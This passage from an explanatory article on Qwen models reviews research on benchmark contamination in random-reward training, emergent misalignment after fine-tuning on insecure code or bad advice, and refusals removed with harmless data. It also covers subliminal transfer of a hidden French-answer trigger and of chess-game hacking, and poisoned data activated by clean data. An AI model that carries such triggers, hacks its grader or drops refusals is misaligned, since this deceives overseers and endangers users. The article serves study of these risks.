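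| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen results are hard to explain without memorization. Being good at mathematics doesn't let a model guess the exact wording of a problem, and the same models scored zero on the newer tests. Qwen3 is also contaminated, and its larger base models have memorized more. The finished Qwen3-8B reproduces much less than its base version, but this may only mean that later training made it less likely to continue a text.

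The researchers also measured how often models could solve these incomplete problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 53.6 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 2.4 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B solved only 1.6 per cent of the complete problems in the same set-up. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6 per cent of the complete problems and 15.0 per cent of the incomplete ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters.

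Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remains accurate on familiar benchmark problems with changed numbers, so it can't be relying only on stored answers. It may also have memorized methods, perhaps from worked solutions in Python.

### Training on new arithmetic

Recognizing a test problem doesn't prove that memory caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems. Each set had 700 problems for training and 300 for testing.

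The results often have long decimals, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would almost always be zero. They gave partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's result and b is the correct one. The full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct result is 100 and the model gives 100.5, the reward drops by 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, to 0.7475.

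With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but never surpassed its own best of 16 attempts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the random-reward gains on MATH-500. Their experiment shows that random rewards don't reliably improve Qwen at unfamiliar arithmetic. But long calculations also require different skills from MATH-500 problems. A habit that helps with geometry or algebra might not help a model multiply fractions to six decimal places, even if neither task was in the training data.

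Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full texts. For Llama and OLMo, it rose on both. The researchers also copied internal signals from the trained Qwen into the version from before this training, and traced the retrieval of correct answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain signals in those layers.

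This fits the memory explanation, but Yan and colleagues assumed part of that conclusion in their design. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so a question that it solved by switching to Python would also count as leaked. Their clean control, LiveMathBench, is more informative. Scores on it rose only slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to format its answers better.

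### Bias in the algorithm

Random rewards might bring out answers the model has memorised or habits it already has. Shao and colleagues propose that this happens through clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each round of training can change a token's probability, usually to 20 per cent either way.

Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Random rewards produce both equally often, so the probability tends to fall back. A token that starts at 0.85 never reaches that limit, because a 20 per cent rise would take it to 1.02. If its probability falls far enough, though, the algorithm ignores further downward pushes and still applies upward ones, which helps it recover. Over many steps, this clipping should therefore favour what the model was already likely to write, such as Python or a memorized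 answer.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in their first version. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they attribute the effect to clipping and add that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Chen and colleagues ran much the same test and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, while clipped ones could decline. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That ratio is not decisive, because random pushes largely cancel out over hundreds of steps and a small consistent bias does not. The conflicting runs are a bigger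 problem for the clipping explanation. With random rewards, two runs with identical settings can produce very different results, so a few runs can't settle whether the explanation is right.

Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are already right. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps. That run, which did not use clipping, later became unstable and collapsed. The Qwen team's QwQ-32B also improved, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not.

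The distilled Llama shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen. It doesn't rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues write that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Their theory also doesn't explain why random rewards would help. They measure the "damage" from random rewards as the useful signal that correct answers lose, which averages n(G − n)/G for a group of G answers with n right. With 16 answers, that is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are. It is also 1.75 if only two are right, so the average alone doesn't favour strong models. They add that rewards for wrong answers harm strong models less, but this only explains why random rewards might do less harm.

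### Fresh problems in 2026

The newest evidence comes from OLMo 2, a model for which Ai2 published copies from many points in training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took one copy from the end of general pre-training and another from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Each copy wrote answers to newly generated mathematics problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both copies on the same answers and rewards, 16 times for each combination.

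| Source of the answers | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training copy | Pre-training | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Pre-training copy | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Mid-training copy | Pre-training | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training copy | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The rise from 13.5 to 80 per cent is large, but it is for the best of 16 runs, and nobody can pick the best run without knowing the right answers. The average gains are much smaller. Still, the mid-training copy gained more from the same data, so something it had learned earlier must have made the difference. It can't have memorized the answers, because these exact problems were new, though its training may have included many similar problems.

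Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. With the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a later OLMo copy improved from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in its best run. Without the instruction, it never got above 23 per cent. The instruction contains no mathematics to learn from, so the training apparently made existing skills easier to use. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

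Contamination therefore can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, although it remains a serious problem for MATH-500 scores. Alibaba emphasized mathematics, science and code before releasing Qwen, which may have left it in much the same state as the mid-training OLMo. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, since a model can have memorized some problems and solve others better in Python, and slight reinforcement, even if accidental, can be enough to make it recall answers and use Python more often.

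Qwen3 is the newest Qwen generation in these contamination tests. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but this is weak evidence about Qwen3.5 or Qwen4.

### Choosing a parent and reading the papers

Qwen is still a sensible base model for reinforcement learning. It did better than Llama at Countdown and at newly generated arithmetic problems, where memorized answers were no help. A developer who prefers Llama for other reasons can first fine-tune it on examples of checking and backtracking, even incorrect ones.

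Before paying for reinforcement learning, the developer should try several prompts on the untrained model, including one without the chat template. If a new prompt provides most of the improvement, there may be little reason to train. The test problems should be newer than the model or come from the developer's own work. It also helps to repeat the training with random rewards, preferably several times because the results vary widely. If random rewards improve the model as much as the real reward does, the real reward isn't contributing anything.

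The summary of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. Readers can look for the same checks in other papers. A method that works on Qwen, Llama and OLMo, tested on problems newer than all three, has much better support than one shown only to add 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

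Contamination also weakens some of the evidence for Qwen's lead over Llama after supervised fine-tuning, since part of its lead in mathematics may come from having memorised the tests. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, whose base model could reproduce the endings of six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Six problems are too few to explain the distilled model's score of 55.5 per cent, but enough to make small differences on that exam unreliable.

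## What fine-tuned models inherit from Qwen

A fine-tune of Qwen3-8B starts as an exact copy of Qwen3-8B, with the same memorized test problems, refusals of dangerous requests and reluctance to discuss Tiananmen Square. Further training changes some of these traits, though not always the ones the developer intended. Researchers have made Qwen models give harmful answers on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentioned, and have removed most of a model's refusals by training it on harmless data. Political restrictions probably survive most fine-tuning, though the evidence is indirect.

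### Insecure code and bad advice

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans.

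Secure code did not have this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that insecure code didn't either when the user's request explained that it was for teaching. The second control is more informative because the answers were identical and only the stated purpose differed, so learning to write bad code can't be the whole cause.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment by Betley and colleagues on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model on insecure code and separately on secure code, with two runs of each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences,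 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10.

GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs. Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 to 1.2 points lower after insecure code than after secure code. A Qwen3 base model with 30 billion parameters showed the effect in one run, and Qwen3-4B showed it in neither.

Fine-tuning on insecure code therefore seems to misalign small Qwen models much less than GPT-4o. The difference is less clear for the largest Qwen models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. The size of the effect isn't directly comparable, because the Qwen models were fine-tuned with adapters, while OpenAI's service fine-tuned the GPT models by a different method.

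Fine-tuning on bad advice causes far more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. In an earlier study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical data. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, got similar results from a model a tenth of that size. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On 168 questions about other subjects, the copies gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. A fourth copy, trained on good medical advice, gave none in 112 attempts, although it answered different questions.

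Format may explain part of the gap between code and advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which includes tests on Qwen2.5-32B, reports that rewriting advice data as coding data, or the reverse, sharply lowered misalignment rates. The usual test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

### Thirteen datasets and eight models

The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained adapters for eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

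Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the model showed the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ how often it did afterwards. A rise from 20 to 40 per cent gives 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible increase.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
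| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the bad answers caused the shift. The two Qwen3 models are in the middle of the table, close to Gemma 3. Insecure code was one of the weaker datasets, with an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions.

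Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate rose only slightly, from 13.5 per cent before training to 13.7 after. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model uses a different mechanism in place of ordinary attention, and the adapters did not modify that mechanism. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited how much the training could change the model. Full fine-tuning might have a larger effect, so it would be premature to call the model immune.

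They also found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. These results can be reconciled, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the table has 70 billion.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. Qwen3-235B had learned 97 per cent of the coding task in one run, and 75 per cent in the other, before its alignment measurably fell. But the version from early in training behaved much like the fully trained one when given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so early stopping may partly hide the misalignment. Training on good examples afterwards can also help. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B recovered after 40 such examples and stayed aligned after another attempt to misalign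 it.

Giordani argues that fine-tuning wears away the alignment training Alibaba added to the base model, rather than creating new bad behaviour. He compared the base, instruction-tuned and insecure-code versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a harmful sentence about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The instruction-tuned version gave the sentence a low probability, and the other two gave it much higher probabilities that were similar to each other. His account is plausible for that model, but it explains less well why a Qwen3 base model, which had no instruction tuning to lose, also got worse in one of two runs.

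### Refusals

Base models may have some safety behaviour before instruction tuning. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5 per cent of 200 harmful requests, compared with 47.5 per cent for a Llama base model and 29.5 per cent for a Ministral one. The instruction-tuned Qwen refused all 200, so a developer who starts from the base model inherits most of the same refusals. The base model may refuse so often because Alibaba filtered the pre-training text or added examples of refusing.

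Those refusals are fairly easy to lose. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deliberate attack that used only harmless training data, so a company screening its customers' data for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100 to 22 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 74 to 6. Qwen still refused more often than Llama, but too rarely to be safe in any useful sense.

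Fine-tuning on harmful data also weakens refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a very small amount caused a severe loss of refusals in Qwen-14B, so using a larger model does not prevent the problem. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports another test with harmful data. After plain fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was 11.3 for Qwen2-7B, 19.5 for Llama3-8B and 26.1 for Gemma2-9B, where lower is better. Qwen again scored better than its rivals, but Qwen2-7B is an old model and the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

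The refusal changes in the table above are probably a better guide than these cases to ordinary fine-tuning, such as training on tax questions or customer calls, because Domingues and colleagues were not trying to remove refusals. Qwen3-8B lost 2.8 points on average and Qwen3-32B lost 1.6. Those averages include many questions that a model has no reason to refuse, so the loss on dangerous requests could be larger. It makes sense for a developer to run the same set of harmful requests before and after training, which costs very little compared with the training itself.

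### Political restrictions

Chinese law restricts what AI models may say about politics, and Qwen's open weights reflect this even when the model runs outside China. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports censorship in 74 per cent of Qwen3-8B's responses to a set of difficult political prompts. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, replied to all 16 prompts in a smaller set, though two of its replies were short stock answers. The other 14 scored near the top of a scale rating how closely they followed the Chinese government's line. On that scale, where 1 is neutral, the model's account of the Tiananmen killings scored 5, while its account of the 1970 Kent State shootings in the United States scored 1.

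Counting refusals alone can therefore be misleading. In *R1dacted* (2025), the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. It does differ from a model that refuses most of them, but the low count doesn't show that the other 10,017 answers were accurate or complete.

Alibaba introduced at least part of the restriction in Qwen2.5 after training the base model, so developers who start from the base version may inherit less of it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the instruction-tuned model's internal signals on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. Sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among these. The same procedure found no such difference between a pair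 of Llama 2 models.

Most small developers start from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. If they fine-tune it on Brazilian tax law, nothing in their data trains it to answer differently about Tiananmen, so I expect the restrictions on that topic to persist.

None of these studies tested a Qwen model on the same political questions before and after an outside developer fine-tuned it. That experiment would be cheap and useful.

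A model can also inherit restrictions from the model it was distilled from. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues that found R1's censorship in the models distilled from it. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models could therefore have acquired restrictions from both Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up traits that the output doesn't visibly contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, as long as it had started from the same model as the teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues report that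 numbers from GPT-4.1 did not have this effect on a Qwen student.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether animal preferences pass between Qwen and Ai2's OLMo through training on numbers. After training on numbers from a Qwen model that preferred cats, OLMo named cats 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent before. Qwen models trained on OLMo's numbers showed no increase for cats, dogs or tigers.

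Dubiński and colleagues found that more serious traits can pass between Qwen models:

- **A skill.** They trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters, then trained a fresh copy on its answers to unrelated requests. The copy's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A Nemotron model from NVIDIA, trained on the same kind of data, stayed at about 9.5.
- **A hidden trigger.** A Qwen3.5-9B teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained only on its numbers did the same for 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names.
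- **Cheating.** Students of a Qwen3.6-27B teacher that hacked a chess game tried to hack it in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9.

In the last two experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. When students saw only the numbers themselves, the French trigger needed 4.5 million sequences and reached 17 per cent at best. Most outside developers train on finished text, so this kind of transfer should usually be weaker for them.

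This matters for Qwen because so many of its derivatives share an exact starting point. Qwen2.5-7B alone has over 1,000 fine-tunes, and anyone who trains one of them on text written by another meets the main condition for transfer. Different sizes of Qwen don't share a starting point, because Alibaba trains them as separate models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this matters in Pythia, a family of small research models. When teacher and student started from identical models, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35.3 points. When teacher and student were different sizes, 18 per cent did, with a median gain of 1.9 points. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is far weaker.

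What a model inherits also depends on how it is fine-tuned. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time on the same data. Adapters are the most common kind of derivative on Hugging Face.

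These results all come from laboratory experiments. None of these researchers found a trait that had spread this way among the models on Hugging Face, and Dubiński and colleagues write that they have not established the effect's practical relevance. Such a trait would be hard to trace, especially where uploaders have left the parent field blank.

### Clean data that activates poisoned data

Developers often combine several public datasets, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking each one separately may not be enough. Most of its experiments used Qwen3-8B. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these "poisoned" lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by an ordinary Qwen3-8B, the student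 answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave two possible causes for the German influence, the number task and the name. Training settles on the task, which doesn't come up in normal conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the influence, which leaves only the name. In a simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the user is Michael is

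L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. If we use the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 0.76.

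The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, under a prompt that said its only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, 6.7 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the training data were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary prompt it was 4.5 per cent, so a normal safety test would have missed the change. Developers should therefore test the model trained on the final data mixture, using the prompts it will be given in use.

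### What outsiders can examine

Researchers could run these experiments only because they had Qwen's weights. Haseeb and Tahir searched their three models fine-tuned on bad advice for the attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, most closely linked to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model. In a test of only nine questions, replacing the output of the financial model's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original Qwen cut its misalignment rate from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent, while replacing the output of random heads didn't reduce it.

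Other studies have located the political content inside Qwen models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies internal signals in Qwen3-8B that correspond to particular pro-government narratives. When the researchers strengthened those signals, the model produced the narratives in reply to "What's on your mind?" *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports traces of Chinese political essays in the changes that fine-tuning made to a Qwen model, and none comparable in OLMo or Llama.

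Even obscure derivatives can be useful in research. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses public Qwen3-14B adapters from Hugging Face, including several that one group saved at different points in the same training run.

Open weights also make it easier to correct mistakes. In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues) reported that trait transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Five months later, Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest transferred most, and that full fine-tuning can pass on a trait if there is far more data. Neither group could have made this comparison on GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes a model.
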